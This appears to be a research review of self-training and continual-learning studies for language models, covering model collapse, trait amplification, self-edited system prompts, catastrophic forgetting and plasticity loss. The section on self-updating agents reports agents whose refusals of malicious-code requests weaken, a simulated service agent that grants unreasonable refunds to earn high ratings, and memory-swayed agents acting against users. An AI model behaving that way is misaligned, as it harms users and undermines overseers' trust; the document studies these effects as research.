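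Zhou's judge, by contrast, ended up accepting almost every wrong answer to school mathematics problems. One likely reason is that a Countdown solution contains everything needed to check it, while a judge of a word problem must also work out whether the solution reflects a correct reading of the question. Even on Countdown, a 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two judging prompts. The instruction-tuned model of the same size rose from just over 60% to more than 80% with either prompt.

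## What else changes over repeated rounds: variety, style, values and safety

A model can keep its test score over repeated rounds while its outputs grow more alike, its style shifts or its refusals weaken. Some of these changes build up with every round, while others level off or fade. Which of these happens often depends on whether each round starts again from something fixed, such as the original data or model.

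### How rare words disappear

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained on text that earlier models wrote. It needs no faulty judge, because chance alone can cause it. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works this out for simple models that choose each word from counts of short word sequences. If a word makes up a share p of the text and a model writes M new words, the chance that the word is missing from the new text is

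(1 − p)^M

A word that appears on average once every 10,000 words has a 37% chance of being missing from a 10,000-word text, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being missing from a 100,000-word text. If the next model learns only from a text without the word, it gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back.

Riis proves that a word's expected share of the text stays the same from one round to the next, even if the word is rare. But chance moves the actual share up and down, and a share that reaches zero stays there. The formula for these fluctuations implies that, when new text replaces all the old text, the chance that two randomly picked words differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/M on average each round. Variety therefore keeps falling, though very slowly if M, the amount of text produced each round, is large.

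An average test score may not show a loss of variety, because common cases may improve while rare ones get worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) lists some earlier signs: frequent tokens gain probability, the number of distinct phrases falls, and accuracy on rare subjects drops. Sampling at a low temperature speeds up the loss, since it removes unlikely words from the next model's training data.

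### Replacing old data or adding to it

Suppose each model learns only one thing from its training text, the average length of a sentence. Each round produces the same number of new sentences, and the sampling error in one round has a variance of v. If the new sentences replace the old ones, each round adds another error of the same size, and the variance after T rounds is Tv. If they join the old ones, each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total and moves the average less. The variance is then

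v · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/T²)

which never exceeds 1.65v. After 100 rounds, replacement has reached 100v.

Mixing in a little human text also stops the growth. If 1% of the sentences in every round are new human ones, they pull the average back slightly, and the variance levels off at about 50v. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. Its lower bound on the damage from pure replacement grows with the square of the number of rounds. That looks too high, because random errors of this kind typically grow only with the square root.

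Experiments with small models show the same contrast. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters got worse when each round's text replaced the previous round's. It remained stable at every sampling temperature tested when the text accumulated instead.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) simulated 500 generations of a simple statistical model that learned from just ten samples at a time. Training each generation on outputs from only the last few models didn't prevent total collapse, in which a single outcome takes all the probability, though including more of these models delayed it. When each generation drew on the real data and the outputs of all earlier models, the deterioration soon levelled off, and only one of 100 simulations collapsed completely.

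Xie and Hu are too sweeping when they call collapse generally irreversible and write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it, given how well models held up when the original data stayed in the mix. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, describe the extent and inevitability of collapse as disputed. They study whether a generator can learn to write only valid new strings when an adversary adds the generator's earlier outputs, including invalid ones, to its examples. If a fixed number of examples must be enough for every possible language, this replay makes no difference to what the generator can learn. If the number may depend on the language, a generator can succeed on some collections of languages without replay but not with it.

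Self-improvement loops usually filter their outputs before training on them, and Riis finds that the filter matters as much as the copying. If the filter selects only for what the existing text already makes likely, the text loses all structure that extends beyond the model's short context. Selecting for something a short-context model can't supply, such as correctness, preserves some of that structure. In an illustration with Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, a filter that favoured passages the model could easily continue kept three-word patterns in use for longer but made the text more repetitive.

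### Fewer distinct choices, with mixed effects on accuracy

In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's choices about its own training varied. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on a stream of passages, one at a time. Before each update, the model listed up to ten of its 28 layers, and the fine-tuning changed only those.

In each training round, the model wrote ten lists for each of 50 passages. The researchers updated the model on each list and scored the list by how well the updated model answered questions about the passage. The full reward also subtracted a penalty for forgetting earlier passages. The researchers then used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a variant of DPO, to make the better lists more likely. In another version, the model chose up to 20 of 56 half-layers.

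After each round, the trained model wrote one list for each of 100 new passages. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions about each passage right after learning it, and then how many of the 100 lists were distinct.

| Units and reward | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers, full reward | 34.3% / 64 | 35.4% / 82 | 33.5% / 39 | 36.5% / 5 |
| Layers, no forgetting penalty | 35.2% / 85 | 34.3% / 85 | 37.5% / 69 | 39.1% / 33 |
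| Half-layers, full reward | 27.3% / 93 | 35.1% / 100 | 6.7% / 99 | 11.0% / 63 |
| Half-layers, no forgetting penalty | 31.4% / 96 | 36.6% / 95 | 34.3% / 76 | 27.6% / 7 |

The paper's table of these results seems to have the two rewards swapped. This report uses the opposite labels, which the paper's text and two of its other tables give for the round 2 figures.

Variety changed little or rose in round 2, then fell in all four settings. Variety was a poor guide to accuracy. With whole layers and the full reward, the model ended with only five different lists but was slightly more accurate than in round 2. With half-layers and no forgetting penalty, variety fell by a similar amount, but accuracy dropped nine points. The largest drop in accuracy, from 35.1% to 6.7%, happened while 99 of the 100 lists still differed.

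Wang and colleagues conclude that the full reward makes variety collapse faster. With the labels corrected, this holds for whole layers but not for half-layers.

IPO was chosen partly to protect variety, because it stops widening a better list's lead over a worse one once that lead reaches a fixed margin. But the margin resets each round, like a KL penalty whose reference model changes, which may explain why the protection wore off.

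### Traits that fade, persist or grow

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on its own outputs usually doesn't strengthen a habit or belief with each generation. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They first trained a model on examples of a trait, then trained each later generation on text from the one before. The seven traits were mystical bliss, superstitious belief in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and "misalignment", which included giving reckless advice.

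GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

| Training method | Starting point of each cycle | When the trait grew |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chat answers | original model | rarely, in a few settings with little data |
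| Fine-tuning on free-form documents | original model | in 12 of 270 trials |
| DPO, restarted | original model | in one configuration, and only until the second cycle |
| DPO, continued | model from the previous cycle | across a wide range of settings |

The exceptions in chat fine-tuning were fragile. Belief in luck grew when the first model learned from 24 examples and each later one from 30 or 40, but with 26 examples at the start, it faded to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated one successful run ten times with the same first model but different random seeds, the growth never reappeared. For sycophancy, it reappeared in five of ten repetitions. When they also retrained the first model, the growth did not reappear in any case they tested. The few exceptions in document training held up somewhat better when the researchers changed the training settings.

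With more data, traits tended to stay at the same level, and in one experiment they did so for 20 cycles. This fits Riis's result for words, although Riis studied much simpler models. Copying need not strengthen or weaken a trait on average, but when the sample is small, chance can change the trait's strength a lot.

In continued DPO, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so they differed largely in the trait itself, and each cycle pushed the model further towards it. Bliss and belief in luck kept growing over the cycles, in some runs to an extreme. No judge assessed the answers. The set-up imitates users who always prefer the newer model, so it shows what a constant preference can do, but not how often one arises. Temporal Self-Rewarding also takes most of its rejected answers from the original model, so it would be natural to look for this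 effect there, although a judge selects its chosen answers.

Models with amplified traits usually wrote worse. One fine-tuned model that had become extremely "lucky" wrote little except emojis. Under continued DPO, the judge's coherence scores stayed fairly high, but sentences were much shorter by the fourth cycle. Answers became less predictable at first as the trait grew, so a check for falling variety would not have caught the change.

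These experiments used single-turn questions and at most about a thousand examples per cycle. Roe and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which political bias did grow as GPT-2 trained on its own articles. Still, restarting from the original model prevented nearly all growth under DPO.

### Six models rewriting their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let models edit their own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, while their weights stayed fixed. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations, and then adopted it, rejected it or declared that no further change was needed. Depending on the run, the model was told to make itself better, told to make itself happier, or given no particular goal. Six models did three runs under each of these conditions, 54 in total, usually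 with a limit of 20 versions per run.

In the runs aimed at self-improvement, Stroganov also compared successive versions. The model answered one of its own test questions under the older prompt and again under the newer one. Then, under the older prompt, it judged the two answers without knowing which was which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times.

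| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Newer version better | Older version better | No consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

(Gemini was no longer available for the comparison.)

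The instruction also affected whether models stopped. They stopped in 15 of 18 runs with no set goal, nine of 18 when the goal was happiness and seven of 18 when it was improvement. Claude Opus rejected 72% of its drafts and usually stopped within three versions, whereas GPT-4o rejected under 4%. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still hadn't stopped. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of the run, but typically about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. Version 50 kept the eight-section structure of version 49 and mainly swapped labels and adjectives, such as "Pioneering" for "Innovative", but GPT-4o described the change as a significant improvement.

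Most of the Claude models' wins came from comparing the first prompt they wrote with no prompt. In their six later comparisons, the newer version won two, the older version won two, and two had no consistent verdict. GPT-5.1's eight-to-three split is only weak evidence of a decline, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a fifth of the time.

GPT-4o reversed its verdict all 20 times when the answers swapped positions, which means it chose by position every time. A judge that guessed at random would have agreed with itself about half the time. The test therefore shows only that any difference between the answers was too small to overcome position bias, not that GPT-4o's answers had stopped changing.

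The models' stated values changed less than their wording. For every model, honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in the first or last prompt of most runs, and no model adopted deception, manipulation or the pursuit of power as a value. But 22 of the 54 runs dropped words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty at some point. Claude Sonnet cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." In one search for happiness, early versions of GPT-4o's prompt mentioned being an AI, but the tenth no longer did.

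The stability of the core values is less surprising because each model's weights stayed fixed while it rewrote its prompt. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values outside the loop, each model's final prompts matched its own answers better than they matched the other models' answers. Fixed weights may therefore keep stated values stable, much as restarting from the original model kept traits stable in Roe and colleagues' experiments. The analysis also covers the content of the prompts, mostly as classified by language models, and not the models' behavior, so a model could keep "honesty" in its prompt and still become less honest.

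### Weaker refusals after self-updating

Tests of behaviour give more reason for concern. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) examined agents that update their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer).

In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on ordinary software tasks for three rounds and drew strategies from its attempts. In the workflow experiment, a program spent 20 iterations searching for the sequence of calls that solved the most coding problems. The researchers tested both agents with 160 requests for malicious code, and later added short instructions to counter the damage. The figures are percentages of those requests.

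| Measure | Before | After self-updating | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory: successful attacks | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Workflow: successful attacks | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |

The added instruction for the memory agent was to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. The one for the workflow was to pay attention to safety when combining answers. Both helped, but neither restored the original level.

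The memory experiment compared a prompt that contained coding strategies with one that didn't, so it can't show whether the harm came from what the agent had learned or whether any long block of coding advice would weaken refusals.

The winning workflow may have refused less often because it generated three answers and picked one, often the most detailed. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the last step always avoided refusals when it could, the agent would refuse only when all three answers were refusals, which would happen 4.8% of the time. That is close to the observed 5.6%, although the low sampling temperature probably made the three answers more alike than this calculation assumes.

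Changes to the weights affected safety more gradually. Shao and colleagues tested models trained on coding problems that the models had generated themselves, and all of them scored lower on safety after training. In a 200-step run with checks every ten steps, safety tended to decline throughout, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training. An agent that had taught itself to use a computer stopped refusing some harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

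Memory could also cause a sudden change. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had begun to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score had collapsed. This result came from a single simulation with ten test questions at each check. In a larger test, the researchers wrote misleading histories for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. With these histories in memory, seven leading models acted against the interests of users or others in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none without memory. A reminder not to treat memories as rules lowered this to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, these rates measure how easily misleading memories can sway an agent but not how often agents acquire them.

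The tool experiments found serious weaknesses but did not measure change over time. Agents that created a tool for a harmless task and reused it in a riskier one acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Even the most cautious model rejected only 7.3% of software containing hidden malicious code. Explicitly telling it to check for safety raised the rejection rate to 69%, so much of the problem was that the model did not check without being told to.

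A later study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), tracked safety over a longer period. Agents collected experience only from harmless tasks in a simulated household, and every 20 steps the researchers measured how often attacks succeeded. The success rate rose sharply at first, then levelled off, and no model returned to its original level of safety. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps, so the plateau may only be a slower decline. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that this could happen when an agent keeps an update because it worked on one task, then reuses it where different safety constraints apply.

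Checking updates before storing them can limit the damage. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a method that tests each proposed memory, typically with 20 to 40 checks. Its best configurations improved performance by about 9% to 12%, while 2.5% to 4.5% of the stored updates later led to unsafe or incorrect behaviour. The risk still grows as updates accumulate. If each stored update independently has a 3% chance of being harmful, an agent that stores 100 of them has a 95% chance of storing at least one harmful update.

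## Learning new tasks without losing old ones

An update that helps a model with one task can harm its performance on others. For example, an agent that learns to ask for missing details before booking a flight may start asking needless questions when users have already given those details. The stability-plasticity dilemma is the problem of letting a system learn new things without damaging what it already does well.

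Stephen Grossberg coined the term "stability-plasticity dilemma" around 1980 in his work on mathematical models of the brain. In neuroscience, plasticity is the ability of synapses, the connections between neurons, to change with experience. The same synapses also hold older memories, so a brain that changed too easily would lose them, and one that changed too little would stop learning.

Artificial neural networks have a severe form of the problem. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on addition problems with a one, then on problems with a two. It quickly lost the old problems as it learned the new ones. Each weight in a network helps produce many answers, and ordinary training adjusts the weights to suit only the current examples. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting. In 1995, James McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain avoids it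 with two systems. The hippocampus records new experiences quickly and replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and can fit them in among older memories.

A system that keeps learning can fail in three ways. It can forget old tasks, what it learns can interfere with tasks it hasn't met yet, and it can lose plasticity, meaning that the same amount of training on something new improves it less than before. It can lose plasticity even if it has forgotten nothing.

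### Measuring gains and losses on a stream of tasks

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how well agents with fixed weights cope when they have to learn one group of tasks after another. Let A(t, k) be the accuracy on task group k after t training tasks, and B_k the accuracy of the starting harness on that group. The training block for group k ends at position e_k, and the whole stream ends at T. For each group they calculate

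plasticity P_k = A(e_k, k) − B_k

forgetting F_k = max( 0, A(e_k, k) − A(T, k) )

interference I_k = average of max( 0, B_k − A(t, k) ) over the checkpoints before the group's block begins

The stability score S is minus the sum of average forgetting and average interference, so its best possible value is zero.

One of their streams has two groups of requests that an agent must handle by calling software functions, for example to book a trip or trade shares. In the first group, BFCL-Miss, the user leaves out a detail and the agent has to ask for it. In the second, BFCL-Base, the user supplies everything and needless questions count against the agent. The method under test, GEPA, reviews the agent's attempts and rewrites a strategy section in its system prompt.

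GEPA started at 53.8% on BFCL-Miss and reached 69.3% after that group's 50 training tasks, so its plasticity was 15.5 points. After another 50 tasks from BFCL-Base, its accuracy on BFCL-Miss fell to 56.3%, a loss of 13.0 points that left a gain of 2.5. On BFCL-Base it rose from 77.3% to 83.8%, with no interference beforehand. Averaged over the two groups, plasticity was 11.0, stability −6.5 and the final gain 4.5 points.

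The loss occurred because the agent asked for missing details less often. It asked in 29.8% of the BFCL-Miss test runs after the first block and 11.2% after the second, because GEPA had replaced the advice to ask with advice to call the functions directly.

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) uses the word plasticity differently, to mean the gain on unseen games per unit of learning cost. Across chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 percentage points per $1,000 and Claude Fable 5 gained 57, although Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level of play. This measure does not account for any performance the agent loses on other tasks as it learns.

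### Four streams and three methods

Chen and colleagues built four task streams, each made up of 50-task blocks, and never told the agent when a new block began. In the topic stream, the agent queries three databases in turn. The workflow stream consists of the two BFCL groups. The domain stream goes from science experiments in a text simulation to BFCL-Base and then to a database. The compound stream has two databases followed by both BFCL groups.

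Every agent ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash and used one of three methods to update its harness. ReasoningBank stores a lesson from each attempt and adds the most similar lesson to the prompt for a new task. GEPA rewrites a section of the prompt that applies to every task. Meta-Harness has a coding agent edit the prompt, memory, skill files and control code, and keeps an edit only if it raises accuracy on validation tasks from the current block.

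The table shows the final gain over the starting harness, then plasticity, then stability, all in percentage points.

| Stream | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.3 / 0.7 / −1.1 | −1.7 / 1.7 / −4.8 | −1.5 / −2.0 / −0.3 |
| Workflow | 4.5 / 8.5 / −4.8 | 4.5 / 11.0 / −6.5 | 4.8 / 3.8 / −0.5 |
| Domain | 2.6 / 1.1 / −0.4 | 6.2 / 4.7 / −2.4 | 1.6 / 4.2 / −3.1 |
| Compound | 2.8 / 3.1 / −1.4 | 5.8 / 7.5 / −3.3 | 0.8 / 2.9 / −4.4 |
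| Average | 2.5 / 3.3 / −1.9 | 3.7 / 6.2 / −4.3 | 1.4 / 2.2 / −2.1 |

After each training task, the agent received a success signal from the environment. For databases, a program ran the agent's query and compared the result with that of a hidden reference query. These losses therefore don't depend on a bad judge. Even with an accurate success signal, an agent can write a lesson that is true of one task but harmful to another.

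Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods trade stability for plasticity. On every stream, GEPA learned the most but was less stable than ReasoningBank. But Meta-Harness did badly at both on the compound stream, where it learned the least and lost the most. It looks stable on the topic and workflow streams mainly because its acceptance test rejected at least half of the proposed edits.

Part of the trade-off also comes from how plasticity and stability are measured. Higher accuracy at the end of a block raises measured plasticity and, if accuracy later falls, lowers measured stability by the same amount. A lucky result at that point therefore makes a method look both more plastic and less stable. The same starting harness scored 77.1% on BFCL-Base in one stream and 79.2% in another, so the measurements do contain some noise. That noise is far too small to explain the 13-point loss in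 the worked case, but differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

### Overwritten prompts and colliding memories

GEPA forgets earlier tasks because all tasks share one prompt. On the topic stream, its rules for the first database, about Formula 1 racing, made up the whole strategy section after the first block, 75.2% after the second and 40.2% after the third. Over the same period, its advantage on that database fell from 7.5 points to 3.5 and then to −2.0. When the BFCL tasks arrived in the compound stream, GEPA condensed seven sections of database advice, totaling 3,386 characters, into one of 1,034 characters.

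A shared prompt also affects tasks the agent has not yet seen. After the two database blocks of the compound stream, the prompt included instructions to explore the files and test commands before answering. On BFCL-Miss, these instructions made the agent more likely to call lookup functions when it should have asked the user a question. Its accuracy fell 6.8 points below that of the starting harness before it had seen any BFCL training tasks.

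GEPA doesn't always overwrite old instructions. On the domain stream, it kept all six of its sections on science experiments word for word and added new ones for the later tasks, so the prompt grew from 4,372 to 7,621 characters and the agent forgot nothing. The tasks in that stream have almost nothing in common, which may have made it easier for the model to identify the old rules as still useful. But GEPA condensed its database sections when the domain changed just as sharply, so the difference between tasks can't be the whole explanation.

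ReasoningBank never rewrites old lessons, but it fails when it retrieves the wrong one. For a BFCL-Miss request, the closest stored request from the same group had an average cosine similarity of 0.837 (1 means identical in direction), and the closest from BFCL-Base had 0.840, so no similarity threshold can separate the two groups. At the end of the workflow stream, 52% of BFCL-Miss tests retrieved a lesson from BFCL-Base. Those lessons encouraged the agent to act without asking, and the gain on BFCL-Miss shrank from 12.5 points to 4.5.

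Retrieving lessons by similarity works well for tasks that look different. On the domain stream, once a group had its own lessons in the store, the agent never retrieved one from another domain. Before that, it always retrieved lessons from other domains, because ReasoningBank adds the closest lesson it has, even if that lesson is only remotely related.

### Successive edits to the weights

Fine-tuning changes weights that earlier lessons also depend on, so a new lesson can disturb any of the old ones. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training data. Given a passage, the model lists statements that follow from it, called a self-edit. Fine-tuning on the self-edit produces an updated model, which answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The self-edits that lead to the best answers become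 training examples, so that the model learns to write more useful ones.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage itself. Fine-tuning on self-edits it wrote before SEAL training gave 39.7%, and fine-tuning on self-edits from GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. After two rounds of SEAL training, the model's own self-edits gave 47.0%. The wording of the prompt for self-edits mattered as much as this training. When the prompt asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, its self-edits gave 49.4% before training and 55.6% after two rounds.

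Zweiger and colleagues then gave the model a series of eight passages and updated it after each one. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as the edits accumulated, but never collapsed completely. As in the agent study, a faulty judge can't explain the decline, because the reward came from questions with known answers. SEAL had no term for retention. The researchers suggest penalising edits that make the model worse on earlier passages, and *Self-Consolidating Language Models* later included such a penalty. *STABLE* (2025) instead adds a check that can reject an edit or scale it down.

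A model can lose accuracy on an old task while keeping the knowledge it needs for that task. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models in stages to classify texts, adding new categories at each stage. Judged by their own answers, the models often seemed to have forgotten the early categories. But when the researchers froze a model and trained a new classifier on its internal representations, they recovered nearly all of the old accuracy. They also tried retraining only the final layer, which turns those representations into words. If the original training had used replay or distillation, this closed 96% to 99% of the gap to a model trained on all categories together. After plain sequential fine-tuning, it closed about three quarters.

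This suggests that some forgetting is easier to repair than it looks. However, retraining the final layer requires examples of the old tasks, and until that is done, users still get wrong answers.

### Why a model's own answers are safer training data

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce examples that usually come from another source, while on-policy training uses the model's own current answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy reinforcement learning on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and tested each on the new task and on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task while leaving old abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only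 by losing old abilities, most steeply in mathematics.

They traced the difference to how far each method moves the model from the original. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and the model gives answer A 60% of the time, answer B 20% and a wrong answer 20%. Reinforcement learning that rewards both good answers equally removes the wrong one and keeps the ratio between A and B. The result is 75% A and 25% B, with a KL divergence of 0.22 from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all happen to use B pushes B to 100%, for a divergence of 1.61. Both models always answer correctly, but the second has changed far more than the task required.

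Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfect solution closest to the starting model. In their experiments, KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting regardless of the training method. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71% in the language models.

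Further tests showed that the algorithm itself did not determine how much a model forgot. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, refreshed as the model changed, caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that used good and bad answers written by others caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers used labels calculated to solve the image task with the smallest possible change.

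Most self-training loops in the earlier sections also learn from the model's own recent answers, so they should share some of this protection. However, it only limits how much the model's behavior on a task changes, and even a small change can be for the worse.

Studies from 2026 mostly confirm that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but they qualify the explanation. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models learned a sequence of tasks by reinforcement learning with little forgetting. Forgetting became severe when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, but also when either of the other two main components was removed, so reinforcement learning alone was not enough. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but made learning slower,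 and that KL divergence alone does not fully predict what a model forgets.

An explicit KL penalty also gives limited protection against forgetting, because training normally computes it on prompts from the current task. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026), this prevents forgetting only if the new prompts are similar enough to the old ones. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), the usual penalty had only a modest effect. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a bound that explains why. To a first approximation, the forgetting from one update is at most a constant times the divergence the update causes on old prompts. Measuring that divergence requires keeping some of the old prompts.

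Models can also lose safety when they learn a new task. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes models that were trained to give safe answers and then trained on school mathematics. The more this second training changed the models, the more their safety and helpfulness scores fell, though larger models lost less.

### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and often there are only examples to learn from. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, turn examples into on-policy training. They use one model in two roles. The teacher sees the question x and a demonstration d of a good answer, while the student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the ones the teacher gives for the same text:

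minimise KL( π(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, d) )

In practice, the teacher was a slowly updated average of recent students, and the reverse direction of the KL divergence worked better than the one in the formula.

The method relies on a teacher that is accurate and close to the original model. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems alone and 100% as the teacher, with a demonstration in its prompt. The demonstration contains the answer, which makes the 100% less impressive, but the researchers read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

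When a model was trained on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn, it kept each skill while learning the next if the training used self-distillation. With supervised fine-tuning, performance on each skill dropped once training on another began. The model also learned new facts better with self-distillation. After training on questions about natural disasters of 2025, it got every detail right in 89% of its answers, compared with 80% with supervised fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, the figures were 98% and 80%.

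Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and took four times as long. It also depends on how well the model learns from a demonstration in its prompt. On the science questions, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse with self-distillation than with supervised fine-tuning, but one with 7 billion scored four points higher and one with 14 billion scored seven points higher. Student models sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" although they had been given no text. The method worked poorly when the new behaviour differed greatly from the old, for example when a model that answered directly had to learn to write out its reasoning. Some forgetting also remained.

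Later papers disagree on how reliable self-distillation is. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) calls the training signal "powerful yet fragile" and argues that training on the model's own text does not by itself produce the small, conservative updates of reinforcement learning. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) proves that self-distillation preserves old tasks while supervised fine-tuning overwrites them, but the setting of the proof excludes some possible conflicts between tasks. The proof therefore does not settle cases like BFCL-Miss and BFCL-Base, where almost identical requests need opposite behaviour.

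### When a model stops learning well

A model can keep everything it knows and still become harder to teach. To measure this, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight small models on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each. After every cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its predictions improved. They then discarded the copy so that Vietnamese stayed new to the original model.

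At first, experience with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Later it began to hurt. The models with 5 and 12 million parameters got worse at learning right after the first cycle, while the one with 83 million did so only after the seventh. If N is the number of parameters, not counting the vocabulary table, the decline begins after about

1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · N^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Larger models therefore last longer, but with diminishing returns: doubling the size of a model multiplies the training it can take before the decline by only about 1.8. Extended to a model with a billion parameters, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits an earlier finding that models of about that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. The largest model in the experiment had only 314 million parameters, however, so predictions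 for today's large models are speculative.

The decline is also gradual. It is counted as starting when learning stops getting easier, but a model with 27 million parameters still learned Vietnamese as well as it had after its first cycle until it had seen 320 billion tokens. The model also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, though more slowly, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for the cause inside the networks. As training went on, many models developed larger weights, more units that were hardly ever active, and attention heads that focused on almost nothing or on almost everything. None of these changes reliably tracked the loss of plasticity.

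Limiting the size of a model's weights may help it learn new tasks. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, or 0.01% with a learning rate of 0.001 and the usual decay setting of 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different decay settings and then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Settings above 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning. For a model with a billion parameters and a long pretraining run, 0.1 gave the best predictions before fine-tuning, but 0.3 gave the best reasoning results after it.

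A lab that chooses its base model by pretraining loss alone may therefore end up with one that learns less well afterwards. Han and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one task at a time, so their results don't show whether the benefit would last through many rounds of updates, or whether a model that learns more readily also forgets more readily.

### Replay, weight penalties and separate modules

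Replay mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data, much as the hippocampus does in McClelland's theory. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one. In this model, supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone drives the old behaviour's share of the mixture to zero. If 10% of the examples are old, that share settles at 10%. Real prompts usually show which task the user means, so a language model need not split its responses between tasks in this way. But without old examples, nothing in the supervised loss preserves the old behaviour.

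Replay takes storage and training time, and it requires old data that may be private or lost. It also helps a harness less than it helps weights. When Chen and colleagues mixed all four groups of the compound stream at random, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because rules for different tasks still had to share the limited space in one prompt. ReasoningBank's gain fell from 2.8 to 2.3, and Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9.

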